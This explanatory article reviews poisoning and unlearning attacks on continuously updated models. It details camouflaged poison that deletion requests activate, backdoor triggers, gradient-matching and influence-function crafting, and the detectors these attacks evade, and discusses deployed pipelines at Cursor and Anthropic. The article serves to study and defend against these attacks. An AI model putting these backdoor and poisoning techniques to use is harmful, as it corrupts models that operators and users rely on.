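# Poisoning and unlearning attacks on models whose training data is continuously added and removed

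## What is a continuously updated training set, and who can change it?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from a training set, the examples that an operator feeds to a training algorithm. In many working systems, new examples arrive after deployment, people withdraw old ones, and the operator updates the model to match. A training set that keeps changing in this way is continuously updated. Research has traditionally assumed what *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) calls a static pipeline, in which the operator gathers the data, trains once and deploys the result. Poisoning and unlearning attacks are attempts to steer, damage or spy on a model through changes to its training set.

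Researchers have mostly studied additions and deletions separately, or allowed one round of each. They have done much less work on an attacker who adds points, deletes some, looks at the updated model and then acts again.

The example here is an imaginary image-sharing site with an automatic filter that sorts uploads into "safe" and "unsafe". Every day moderators label a few thousand new uploads, and the operator adds them to the training set. Users can ask the site to delete their photos. The operator collects these requests and carries them out every Friday, updating the filter so that the deleted photos no longer influence it. Weekly batches are realistic. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, assume that operators buffer deletion requests and process them in periodic rounds, because updating a model after each one is impractical. Anyone with an account can add a photo to the training set, have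 it removed, and see how the filter classifies the next upload.

### Poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training points so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the filter's overall error rate, say by flooding the moderators' queue with photos they are likely to mislabel. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. Di and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the filter to pass a politically damaging picture of a public figure as safe while handling everything else normally.

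A backdoor is a learned association with a trigger. The attacker contributes "safe" photos with a small yellow square in one corner, the filter learns to connect the square with safety, and an unsafe photo with a yellow square then gets through. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, class backdoors as a special kind of targeted attack. In other targeted attacks, the attacker has to choose the picture before crafting the poison, but an attacker with a backdoor can add the trigger to any picture later.

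An attack with any of these aims can use "clean-label" poison, meaning that each poisoned point looks normal and has the label a human reviewer would give it. Di and colleagues meet this criterion by changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so that a photo of a dog still looks like the same dog and keeps the label "dog". They concede that the criterion is subjective.

### Unlearning

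Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if specified points had not been in its training data. Erasing a photo from the database doesn't achieve this, because the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, may still reflect it. The straightforward remedy is retraining, in which the operator discards the filter and trains a new one on the remaining photos. This may take an afternoon for a small filter, but retraining a large model every week would cost too much.

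Exact unlearning gives an output with the same distribution as retraining from scratch without the deleted points. The definition compares distributions rather than parameters because training is partly random, and two runs on the same photos in a different order produce different filters. Every possible filter must be just as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Approximate unlearning only comes close to this, usually with less computation. One such method takes a single corrective step in the parameters (a Newton update), then adds random noise to hide the small remaining trace of the deleted photo.

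The best-known method for exact unlearning in neural networks is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). Deleting a point takes a lot of computation when every point can influence every parameter, so SISA limits how far each point's influence can spread (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Unlearning*). Suppose the image site holds 100,000 photos. The operator splits them at random into ten shards of 10,000 and trains a model on each shard independently. To classify an upload, the operator combines the ten models' predictions by vote. Within each shard, the operator also divides the photos into, say, five slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the parameters at each step.

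Now a user deletes a photo that is in slice 4 of shard 7. The operator restores model 7's parameters from after slice 3 and redoes the last two training steps without the photo. The other nine models were not trained on it, so they stay as they are.

With S shards and R slices per shard, the best-case speed-up over full retraining is (R + 1)S/2 for a single request, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices. With that configuration, Bourtoule and colleagues report much smaller measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Much of the gap comes from handling several requests together. Eight requests that fall at random on 20 shards affect between six and seven of them on average, so about a third of the ensemble needs some retraining. Sharding stops saving time once the number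 of requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

Accuracy also falls, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The loss was under two percentage points on the two simple tasks. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was 19.45 points (counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's top five), for a speed-up of only 1.36 times. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss to roughly two points. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the design to delete a whole category of images at once.

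Differential privacy comes up constantly in this literature and does a different job. It is a bound on how much a change in one input record can alter the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Take two training sets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes O. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including one user's photo in the training data can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that even this small influence means differential privacy cannot substitute for unlearning as they define it. Only ε = 0 would guarantee that a photo had no influence, but then the model could not learn from any of the photos.

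### The update sequence

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, give the formal model that fits the image site best. Training starts from a dataset D⁰. An update u is a pair: a data point, and the instruction to add or delete it. After round t the dataset is

Dᵗ = Dᵗ⁻¹ ∘ uᵗ,

where the circle means "apply the update". The ordered list u¹, u², u³ and so on is the update sequence. After each round the operator publishes something, written ψᵗ. It could be the model itself, or only its verdicts on some photos.

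A requester chooses which points to add or delete. The requester stands for everyone who sends requests, honest or not, and can base each update on the whole history so far, so uᵗ may depend on ψ⁰, u¹, ψ¹ and everything else up to ψᵗ⁻¹. A requester is adaptive if it uses the published outputs to choose updates, and nonadaptive if it could have written out the full sequence before the first model appeared.

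An example with four updates shows how this works. Each photo is a number between 0 and 100, and the filter gives a new photo the label of the nearest photo in the training set. An attacker wants to get a photo at position 50 past the filter, and the operator publishes the filter's verdict on that photo after every round.

| Round | Update | Training set afterwards | Verdict at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
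| 0 | none | 20 safe, 70 unsafe, 90 unsafe | unsafe |
| 1 | add 40 safe | 20 safe, 40 safe, 70 unsafe, 90 unsafe | safe |
| 2 | add 45 unsafe | 20 safe, 40 safe, 45 unsafe, 70 unsafe, 90 unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | delete 45 unsafe | 20 safe, 40 safe, 70 unsafe, 90 unsafe | safe |
| 4 | delete 20 safe | 40 safe, 70 unsafe, 90 unsafe | safe |

In round 1 the attacker, having seen the verdict "unsafe" on the photo at 50, uploads a harmless photo at 40, which becomes its nearest neighbour. In round 2 another user happens to upload a photo at 45 that the moderators label unsafe, and the attack fails. In round 3 the attacker notices this and persuades that user to withdraw the photo. In round 4 a long-standing user closes an account. The final training set has one safe photo and two unsafe ones, as the first did, but the verdict on the photo at 50 has changed from unsafe to safe.

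This toy filter does no real training, so erasing a record is already exact unlearning. For other models Gupta and colleagues need a definition of success, and theirs covers the whole sequence. Let E be any set of possible models. With probability at least 1 − γ over the updates that the requester makes, an unlearning method must satisfy, in every round,

Pr[updated model ∈ E] ≤ exp(α) · Pr[model retrained on Dᵗ ∈ E] + β.

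When α, β and γ are all zero, no set of models can be more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The same holds for the set's complement, so the two probabilities must be equal, which is exact unlearning. Larger values allow approximate unlearning. SISA guarantees exact unlearning when requests are nonadaptive, but not when they depend on earlier outputs.

Most deletion attacks in the literature assume a two-round setting, with one round of training, one round of unlearning, and no later additions or deletions. In Gupta and colleagues' notation, this is D⁰ followed by a single batch of deletions. The attacker can see at most one published model before making the final move and, unlike the attacker in the table, can't repair a failed attempt.

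Di and colleagues study a setting with one round of learning and one of unlearning, and show that deleting some training points can uncover poison that those points were hiding. Their closing discussion leaves "even more dynamic systems", in which points come and go online, to future work. The two-round result may well carry over to many rounds, since an attacker can leave the extra ones unused. But other people's additions and deletions continue during those rounds and can undo or strengthen the attack.

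### What an attacker can do

Liu and colleagues divide the people around an unlearning system into those who contribute data, those who request deletions, and those who query the model. They note that an attacker with several of these roles is generally stronger. On the image site, every account holder has all three. For a system that changes continuously, listing the attacker's powers one by one is more useful, because papers assume different combinations of powers and their results depend on the combination.

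Poisoning papers usually assume that an attacker can add only a small number of training points, as when anyone can contribute a few items to a public dataset. The assumption that an attacker can alter or erase other people's records is harder to justify, as Di and colleagues acknowledge.

It is reasonable to assume that attackers can delete their own points, because a right to erasure lets every contributor do so. Attackers also know exactly what those points contain, because they created them.

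An attacker could also change the training set indirectly, by causing other people to delete their data. Gupta and colleagues illustrate how such deletions could happen without anyone intending to harm the model, though they don't report a real case. In their scenario, security researchers publish an attack that identifies a particular group of people in the training data, and members of that group ask for their data to be deleted. An attacker could try to provoke the same wave of requests on purpose.

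An attacker may see as little as a single label or as much as a full copy of the model's parameters, with confidence scores in between. Di and colleagues assume an attacker with extensive access, who knows the architecture of the victim's model and can compute gradients (the quantities training uses to adjust parameters) on a trained copy. They leave attacks without such access as another open problem, although in their tests poison made for one architecture also worked when the victim used a different one.

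Finally, an attacker who can trigger the damage with a deletion request can choose when it happens, such as the week before an election. In ordinary poisoning, the damage begins when the operator deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over the date. Waiting also lets the attacker collect more published models before acting, but the operator may clean the data or change the filter in the meantime.

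### Retraining and incremental training

The operator's training method determines how much of the dataset's history an attacker can exploit. Retraining from scratch produces a model that depends only on the current dataset and fresh randomness, regardless of how the dataset reached its present state. An operator who trains incrementally starts from the last model's parameters and adjusts them with new data only, so the result also depends on the order of updates and on points that have since been removed.

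A model with one parameter w shows how incremental training differs from full retraining. Suppose w starts at 0 and incremental training moves it halfway towards each new data point. Training on 10 and then 0 moves w to 5 and then to 2.5. In the reverse order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 5. If the operator then deletes the 10 from the database, w doesn't change. Full retraining that sets w to the average of the data would give 5 in either order, and 0 after the 10 is deleted.

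A neural network, which may have millions of parameters or more, is trained in steps that each build on all the steps before. Every step after the model sees a data point therefore depends implicitly on that point, which Bourtoule and colleagues list among the reasons why unlearning is difficult. This is also why SISA saves parameters during training. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the update algorithm receives the previous dataset, the new request and a saved state, so it can either retrain from the data or continue from the saved state.

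### Pipelines in use

The clearest public accounts of rapid updating come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. It therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

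By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good.

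Both pipelines are incremental and depend on feedback about the version users currently have. In the formal model's terms, the additions are therefore adaptive even if every user is honest, because each user reacts to the latest version's output. Neither account discusses users who deliberately give false feedback. The regression tests would presumably catch a broad loss of quality, but it is unknown whether they would catch a change on a few chosen inputs.

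Anthropic updates its chatbot Claude more slowly, which is probably closer to the norm. Jain says most other providers of language models train on static datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic trains on new or resumed chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and may then keep the data for up to five years (Anthropic, 2025). The company therefore adds data continuously but releases models at intervals.

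These companies' deletion promises concern stored data and future training. Anthropic says that it removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days, and that it will not use a person's chats for future training once that person turns the training setting off. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that deleted conversations are also excluded from future training. Cursor's *Delete your account* says that the company removes account data within 30 days. An earlier version of Cursor's *Security* page was more explicit about models than most such documents. It said that the company would not immediately retrain existing models after a user deleted an account, though future models would exclude the data. By June 2026, the page no longer included that sentence.

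None of this is evidence that operators routinely unlearn individual records from large deployed models, and the research suggests they do not. Pan and Wang call retraining a large language model from scratch prohibitively expensive and describe repeated unlearning as underexplored. They report that fine-tuning the model for each request adds costs each time, reduces its general ability and sometimes lets deleted knowledge return. They propose leaving the parameters unchanged and giving the system written rules about what to refuse.

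Deletion can still matter to an attacker when a company uses no special unlearning algorithm. If the company trains its next model from scratch on the remaining data, it gets the model that exact unlearning would have produced, but several months later. Di and colleagues used this kind of retraining in most of their experiments.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies on grounds such as withdrawn consent and has exceptions. The article does not mention trained models, so how it applies to them depends largely on whether a model itself contains personal data. In 2020 draft guidance quoted by Gupta and colleagues, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining or deleting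 the model. Di and colleagues saw that draft and a 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and the maker of a photo-storage app as signs that the duty may extend to models.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It asked regulators to judge case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. Neither the article nor the opinion requires retraining after every deletion request.

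## How can a deletion request set off a hidden poisoning attack?

Suppose the operator of the image site honours deletion requests fully, by removing the photos and retraining the filter without them. An attacker can then use a deletion request to activate poison that is already in the training set. Di and colleagues introduced this attack. It uses poison points, which push the filter towards the wrong verdict on one chosen picture, and camouflage points, which suppress that effect for as long as they remain in the data. The attack has four steps:

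1. The attacker uploads a few hundred poison photos and a few hundred camouflage photos.
2. The operator trains the filter on everything. It rejects the chosen picture, as it should, and its overall accuracy is normal.
3. The attacker asks the site to delete the camouflage photos.
4. The operator retrains the filter without them. The filter now passes the picture as safe.

The operator carries out step 4 correctly. Removing the camouflage leaves the clean photos and the poison in the training set, so correct unlearning produces an ordinary poisoned model, and better unlearning wouldn't prevent the attack.

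Approximate unlearning doesn't help much either. Di and colleagues expect the attack to work against any approximate method with a proven guarantee, and the definition from *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows why. Suppose retraining has only a 10% chance of producing a model that classifies the chosen picture correctly. With α = 0.1 and β = γ = 0, the unlearned model's chance of being correct is at most exp(0.1) × 10%, or about 11%, so the attack succeeds at least about 89% of the time.

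Defenders face the same problem when they try to clean up a poisoned model. If they find and delete only some of the poison and then retrain, the rest will restore the backdoor. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining healed only 40.68% of the poison in its tests, compared with 93.72% for a method that repairs the trained model directly.

### Exact cancellation

In one simple case the camouflage cancels the poison perfectly. Let the label y be +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and let f(x, θ) be the score that a filter with parameters θ gives to photo x. A positive score means "unsafe". The linear loss is

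ℓ = −y f(x, θ),

which falls as the score moves towards the correct label. For every poison point (x, y), the attacker adds the camouflage point (x, −y), the same photo with the opposite label. Together they contribute

−y f(x, θ) + y f(x, θ) = 0

to the total loss, whatever θ is. The total loss on the full training set therefore equals the total loss on the clean photos for every θ. The gradients are equal too, so training on all the data is equivalent to training on the clean photos alone. Deleting the camouflage removes the second term and leaves the first.

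This example has one poison point and one camouflage point. Each photo is represented by two numbers (x₁, x₂), and its score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The operator minimises the total linear loss plus ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), a penalty that stops the parameters growing without limit. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = Σ yᵢxᵢ, so each photo's coordinates are multiplied by its label and added to θ.

The clean set has two unsafe photos at (1, 0) and two safe ones at (−1, 0), which gives θ = (4, 0). The attacker wants to get an unsafe photo at (1, 2) past the filter. A poison photo at (0, 3) labeled "safe" adds (0, −3) to θ, and a camouflage copy labeled "unsafe" adds (0, 3).

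| Training set | θ | Score of the picture at (1, 2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos only | (4, 0) | 4 | unsafe |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | (4, 0) | 4 | unsafe |
| Clean and poison, after the deletion | (4, −3) | −2 | safe |

The four clean photos keep their scores of 4 and −4 throughout, so an accuracy test on similar photos would reveal nothing.

Di and colleagues tried this label flipping on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The cancellation is only partial because an SVM normally uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f), where y is the label and f is the score. While the photo's score is between −1 and 1, a pair adds a constant 2 to the loss, which doesn't affect training. Outside that range, it adds 1 + |f|, which does affect training.

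Label flipping also has practical weaknesses. A moderator may notice that the camouflage photos have wrong labels, and the operator can defeat the attack by removing every photo that appears with both labels. The method is also limited to problems with two classes.

### Camouflage with honest labels

For neural networks, Di and colleagues use gradient matching, which they adapt from *Witches' Brew*, a poisoning method that Geiping and colleagues published in 2021. Training uses the gradient to move a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The attacker wants each training step on the camouflage to also make the model better at classifying the chosen picture correctly.

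To get it, the attacker takes photos from the picture's true class and adjusts their pixels slightly. The aim is to make their combined gradient, g_c, point the same way as the gradient for the chosen picture with its true label, g_t. The adjustment minimises

ψ = 1 − cos(g_t, g_c),

which is 0 when the two directions coincide and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker makes the poison in the same way, but with photos from the wrong class and with the wrong label for the chosen picture. In one trial the target was a photo of a deer, the poison consisted of altered birds, and the camouflage consisted of other deer, also altered. Every image kept its honest label.

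Ideally, the gradients would match at all the parameters the operator's model might pass through during training, but finding such images is computationally intractable. The attacker therefore matches them at one fixed model for each set of images. The attacker uses a model trained on clean data for the poison and a model trained on clean data plus poison for the camouflage, because the second model makes the mistake that the camouflage has to correct. The operator's training run starts from different random parameters and may never come near either model, which is a likely reason the camouflage sometimes fails.

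This is why the attacker needs a trained copy of the model. An attacker who had the operator's training data could use it to train one. On the image site, most of that data is other people's uploads, so the attacker would probably have to use a similar collection instead. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since generating a set of poison or camouflage images for a neural network took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor.

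### How often the attack worked

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. For the SVM, Di and colleagues merged the classes into animals and machines and ran ten trials, each with its own target. For convenience, they altered existing training images instead of adding new ones, and did not expect this to change the results qualitatively.

With gradient matching, the attacker controlled 100 poison images and 200 camouflage images. When pixels could change by up to 16, poisoning succeeded in 100% of trials and camouflage in 70%. When they could change by up to 8, poisoning succeeded in 70% and camouflage in 100%. Accuracy stayed at about 81.6% throughout. With label flipping and changes of up to 16, camouflage worked in only 40% of trials, though the attacker had half as many camouflage images.

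Di and colleagues count camouflage as successful only in trials where the poison worked once the camouflage was removed, so the success rate of the whole attack is the poisoning success rate multiplied by the camouflage success rate. For gradient matching on the SVM, the attack succeeds in 70% of trials at both settings.

For neural networks, they tested six standard image classifiers. Their summary puts camouflage success at 70% or more on four of them (VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and at roughly 30% on the other two, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. The detailed results in the appendix differ on one point, with 50% for ResNet-34. There were only five trials per network, with 300 poison and 300 camouflage images in each, and the percentages correspond to these counts:

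| Network | Poisoning worked | Camouflage also worked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

The whole attack therefore worked in 14 of 30 trials. This shows that the attack is possible, but there were too few trials to rank the networks. Even the best result, four successes in five trials, is compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Results elsewhere in the paper are also noisy. With ResNet-18, 500 poison images and 500 camouflage images, camouflage worked 80% of the time in one set of trials and 20% in another, which used different random seeds and perhaps fewer attempts at crafting the images.

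Di and colleagues argue that a low success rate is not a serious obstacle, because an attacker can test several versions privately and upload one that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The experiments used a new target in every trial, but a real attacker would keep trying with the same picture. Some pictures may be hard to attack, so the attempts may not be independent.

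An attacker needs roughly as many camouflage points as poison points, and has to keep them in the data until they choose to trigger the attack. With 500 poison images on ResNet-18, camouflage worked 80% of the time when there were 500 or 750 camouflage images, but only 40% of the time when there were 250. When Di and colleagues randomly removed between 5% and 40% of both kinds of points before training, the whole attack's success rate varied between 20% and 80% with no clear trend. The attack can therefore survive some losses, but five trials per setting are too few to show how many.

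Larger images were harder to attack. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, poisoning succeeded in only 25% to 50% of trials, and camouflage worked in 50% to 100% of those successful trials. These attacks altered about 13% of the training data, and accuracy changed by up to seven percentage points. On an image site with 100,000 photos, that would be 13,000 photos, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who contributes only a small number.

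Almost all of these experiments used full retraining, except those with Amnesiac Unlearning, an approximate method that records the parameter change from every training batch. To delete a point, the operator subtracts the changes from the batches that contained it, then briefly trains on the remaining data. Poisoning worked in two of five trials, and camouflage worked in both of those. Accuracy fell from 91.3% for the clean model to between 72% and 77% for the poisoned and camouflaged ones, a drop that any operator would notice.

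### From one picture to a backdoor

This method works poorly for getting many pictures past the filter. When Di and colleagues increased the number of targets from two to ten but kept the total number of altered images the same, poisoning success fell from 70% to 21% and camouflage success from 40% to 15%. Later researchers have mostly worked on backdoors, which are better suited to attacks on many pictures. These researchers measure success differently, as the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

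*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two such attacks. One needs no poisoned data. The attacker contributes ordinary photos, computes which deletions and which faint trigger pattern would together produce a backdoor, and then requests those deletions. The calculation balances three aims: correct predictions on normal images, wrong predictions on images with the trigger, and few deletions.

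On CIFAR-10 with a simple approximate unlearning method, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time after deleting 2.1% of the training data, although the attacker had to own 10% of the data to have enough photos to choose from. Random deletions with a random trigger succeeded 1.8% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the deletions, because the trigger changed too, and a carefully computed trigger could account for some of the difference. Such patterns can fool many image classifiers that nobody has tampered with. In a test where the attacker owned 40% of the training set, the success rate remained at about 75% when 60% of the deleted points came from other users.

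In their other attack, Liu and colleagues poison between 0.5% and 1% of the data with a trigger hidden in the fine texture of the images. They use only images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so every label stays correct. The attacker then strengthens the weak backdoor by deleting certain ordinary photos, without needing purpose-made camouflage. The attack's success rate was 23.0% to 37.4% before deletion and 45.0% to 86.3% afterwards. In the 86.3% case, the attacker owned half the training set, and the model's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.4%.

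In the same year, *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong) designed camouflage for backdoors by estimating how much each point influences the model. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) uses a much simpler method that requires no access to the operator's model and no extra data. The poison consists of images with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, while the camouflage consists of images with the same trigger, a little random noise and the correct label. Because the trigger appears with conflicting labels, the model doesn't learn to rely on it. Once the attacker has the camouflage deleted, only the false association is left.

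The results were far stronger than in the earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate across four kinds of trigger was 99.06% with poison alone, 17.89% with camouflage added, and 99.31% after exact unlearning of the camouflage. By definition, exact unlearning should return the success rate to about the poison-only level.

But Alam and colleagues needed a lot of data. They used five camouflage images for each poison image, and the poison images equaled 1% to 10% of the clean data, depending on the trigger. In total, the attacker added 6% to 60% of the size of the clean dataset. Many of the poison images also have plainly wrong labels, which the image site's moderators could catch.

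*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack without that weakness. Every image keeps its true label, and the attacker deletes only images they submitted. One neural network generates the triggers and another generates the camouflage. The attacker trains both by repeatedly simulating the operator's training and unlearning on a local substitute model. As in gradient matching, the camouflage must produce gradients that oppose those of the backdoor. The attacker poisons 1% of the data, uses 3% as camouflage, and on CIFAR-10 later deletes 250 of the camouflage images.

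| | Liu and colleagues, attack with poison | Alam and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Full access, or queries only | None | None, but a similar substitute model and extra data |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs), Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 |
| Success before deletion | 23.0–37.4% | 6.6–17.9% | 8.9–14.4% |
| Success after deletion | 45.0–86.3% | 93.8–99.3% | 80.3–89.0% |
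| Defences tested | Two methods that look for poisoned training points | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix | Fine-pruning, STRIP |

The success rates in the first column are for an attacker with full access. When the attacker could only query the model, Liu and colleagues measured success rates between 49.1% and 77.3% after deletion, depending on how closely the attacker's substitute model resembled the real one.

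Zhao and colleagues also tested whether deleting the camouflage was what activated the backdoor. They used First-Order unlearning, an approximate method that changes the model's parameters to increase the loss on the deleted points. Deleting the camouflage raised the attack's success rate from 12.67% to 87.87%. Applying the same update to the unaltered originals of those images raised it to 36.78%. About a third of the increase may therefore come from the disturbance that any such update causes.

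Another of their controls is harder to reconcile with the main results. The attack had a success rate of 60.72% on a model trained on the same poison without camouflage. Exact unlearning should not raise the rate much above that, because at best it gives the model that the operator would have trained without the camouflage. An approximate update can overshoot, which would explain the 87.87%. Yet Zhao and colleagues report 89.01% with SISA, an exact method. Their SISA model was an ensemble of two shards and the control was a single model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and they don't give one.

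All of these experiments used the two-round setting. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extension by Lu and colleagues to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Would a poison filter catch it?

The attacker's points still have to get into the training set, and researchers already know how to look for poison. In 2022, Yang and colleagues published a defence against the gradient-matching method that Di and colleagues use. Di and colleagues concede that this defence may also stop their attack, but they don't report testing it. They say the defence appeared after the first version of their paper, but they posted that version in December 2022, several months after Yang and colleagues presented the defence at a conference.

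Their main reply is that an attacker can use another method of making poison, and the operator will still activate it by unlearning. They support this with ten trials of Bullseye Polytope, a technique that makes the poison images resemble the target in the model's internal representation. Poisoning succeeded 90% of the time, and camouflage succeeded 67% or 78% of the time, depending on the number of camouflage images. The later backdoor attacks are better support for the reply, since they activate quite different kinds of poison in the same way.

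The reply shows that the route exists. To use it against a particular operator, an attacker must still get some kind of poison past that operator's filter, and the evidence that this can be done is thin. Di and colleagues argue that filters that look for outliers would fail because the altered images lie about as far from their class average as clean images do, but they show this similarity for only one successful attack.

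Backdoor detectors have been tested more extensively, but mostly on the model before deletion. STRIP blends an input with other images and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern that sends every image to one class, and Beatrix looks for unusual activity inside the network. Alam and colleagues found that all three could detect a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 when there was one camouflage image per poison image, but not when there were five. But after the deletion, the operator has an ordinary backdoored model, the kind these detectors were designed for. An operator who checks the filter only before its first release would miss the backdoor. Repeating the check after each Friday's deletions would give the operator a better chance of finding it.

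Repeating the check may not be enough against Zhao and colleagues' attack. They tested STRIP after the deletion too, and it still couldn't reliably separate images with the trigger from clean ones. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, weakened the activated backdoor only when it also seriously reduced the model's accuracy.

A filter that removes the poison stops the attack, but one that removes only the camouflage can help the attacker, because it has the same effect as the deletion request the attacker planned to make.

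## What can an attacker gain from adding and removing points over many rounds?

An attacker who activates a backdoor by deleting its camouflage can't use that camouflage again. In the two-round setting, the attacker can do nothing more if the operator then finds the backdoor or later training gradually removes it. The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly divides the life of an unlearning system into training, unlearning and later use. The image site has no final phase, because its users keep uploading and deleting photos, and the attacker can keep doing the same.

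Extra rounds could help an attacker choose when the attack becomes active, switch it off again, renew poison that training has weakened, check progress on published models, and spread requests over many accounts. Experiments support the claims about timing and, with some reservations, renewal. A calculation under strict assumptions suggests that an attacker could switch the attack off. Researchers have tested parts of the claims about checking progress and spreading requests, and the rest is inference.

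### Choosing the moment

UBA-Inf, the backdoor attack by Huang and colleagues, shows most directly how an attacker can use timing. The attacker is an ordinary customer of an online machine learning service, who can add data, request deletions and query the model but can't see its parameters. To prepare, the attacker needs some images similar to the operator's and a public image classifier to stand in for the operator's model. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training set to supply these images.

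The camouflage starts out as it does in Alam and colleagues' attack, as images with the trigger and their correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the pixels with the help of an influence function, which estimates how a small change to one training point would alter the trained model's loss on another. For a camouflage point z = (x, y) and a poison point z′, the estimate is

I(z, z′) = −∇θℓ(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θℓ(z, θ),

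where ℓ is the loss, θ stands for the parameters of the substitute model, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor gives the change in z's training gradient when its pixels change, H⁻¹ converts that into a shift in the parameters, and the first factor converts the shift into a change in the loss on z′. The attacker moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss on the poison, by at most 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. A higher loss on the poison means a weaker link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

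This makes the camouflage economical. On CIFAR-10, 200 camouflage images suppressed 600 poison images, and together they made up 1.6% of the training set. Alam and colleagues needed five camouflage images for each poison image, though they also hid the backdoor a little better. Huang and colleagues then deleted the camouflage with several unlearning methods. These are their results for a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10:

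| Unlearning method | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 21.94% | 100.00% | 93.26%, 93.48% |
| SISA, three shards | 12.26% | 99.98% | 90.76%, 90.65% |
| SISA, five shards | 17.01% | 99.94% | 88.74%, 88.68% |
| PUMA | 21.94% | 80.44% | 93.26%, 89.50% |
| GBU | 21.94% | 83.60% | 93.26%, 90.53% |

Two of the unlearning methods, PUMA and GBU, are approximate. PUMA estimates the influence of the deleted points and compensates by reweighting the remaining data. GBU needs only the deleted points, and replaces their gradients with those of slightly altered copies. Unlearning with either method activated the backdoor, but accuracy fell by about three or four percentage points, which an attentive operator might notice. When the training data was split into five shards, the attacker had to add 3% of the training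 data instead of 1.6%.

Deleting the camouflage makes an attack succeed only if the poison is effective without it. Two of the four triggers rely on correctly labeled images, and one of these, LC, barely works on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. Full retraining without the camouflage raised its success rate there from 0.02% to only 5.15%.

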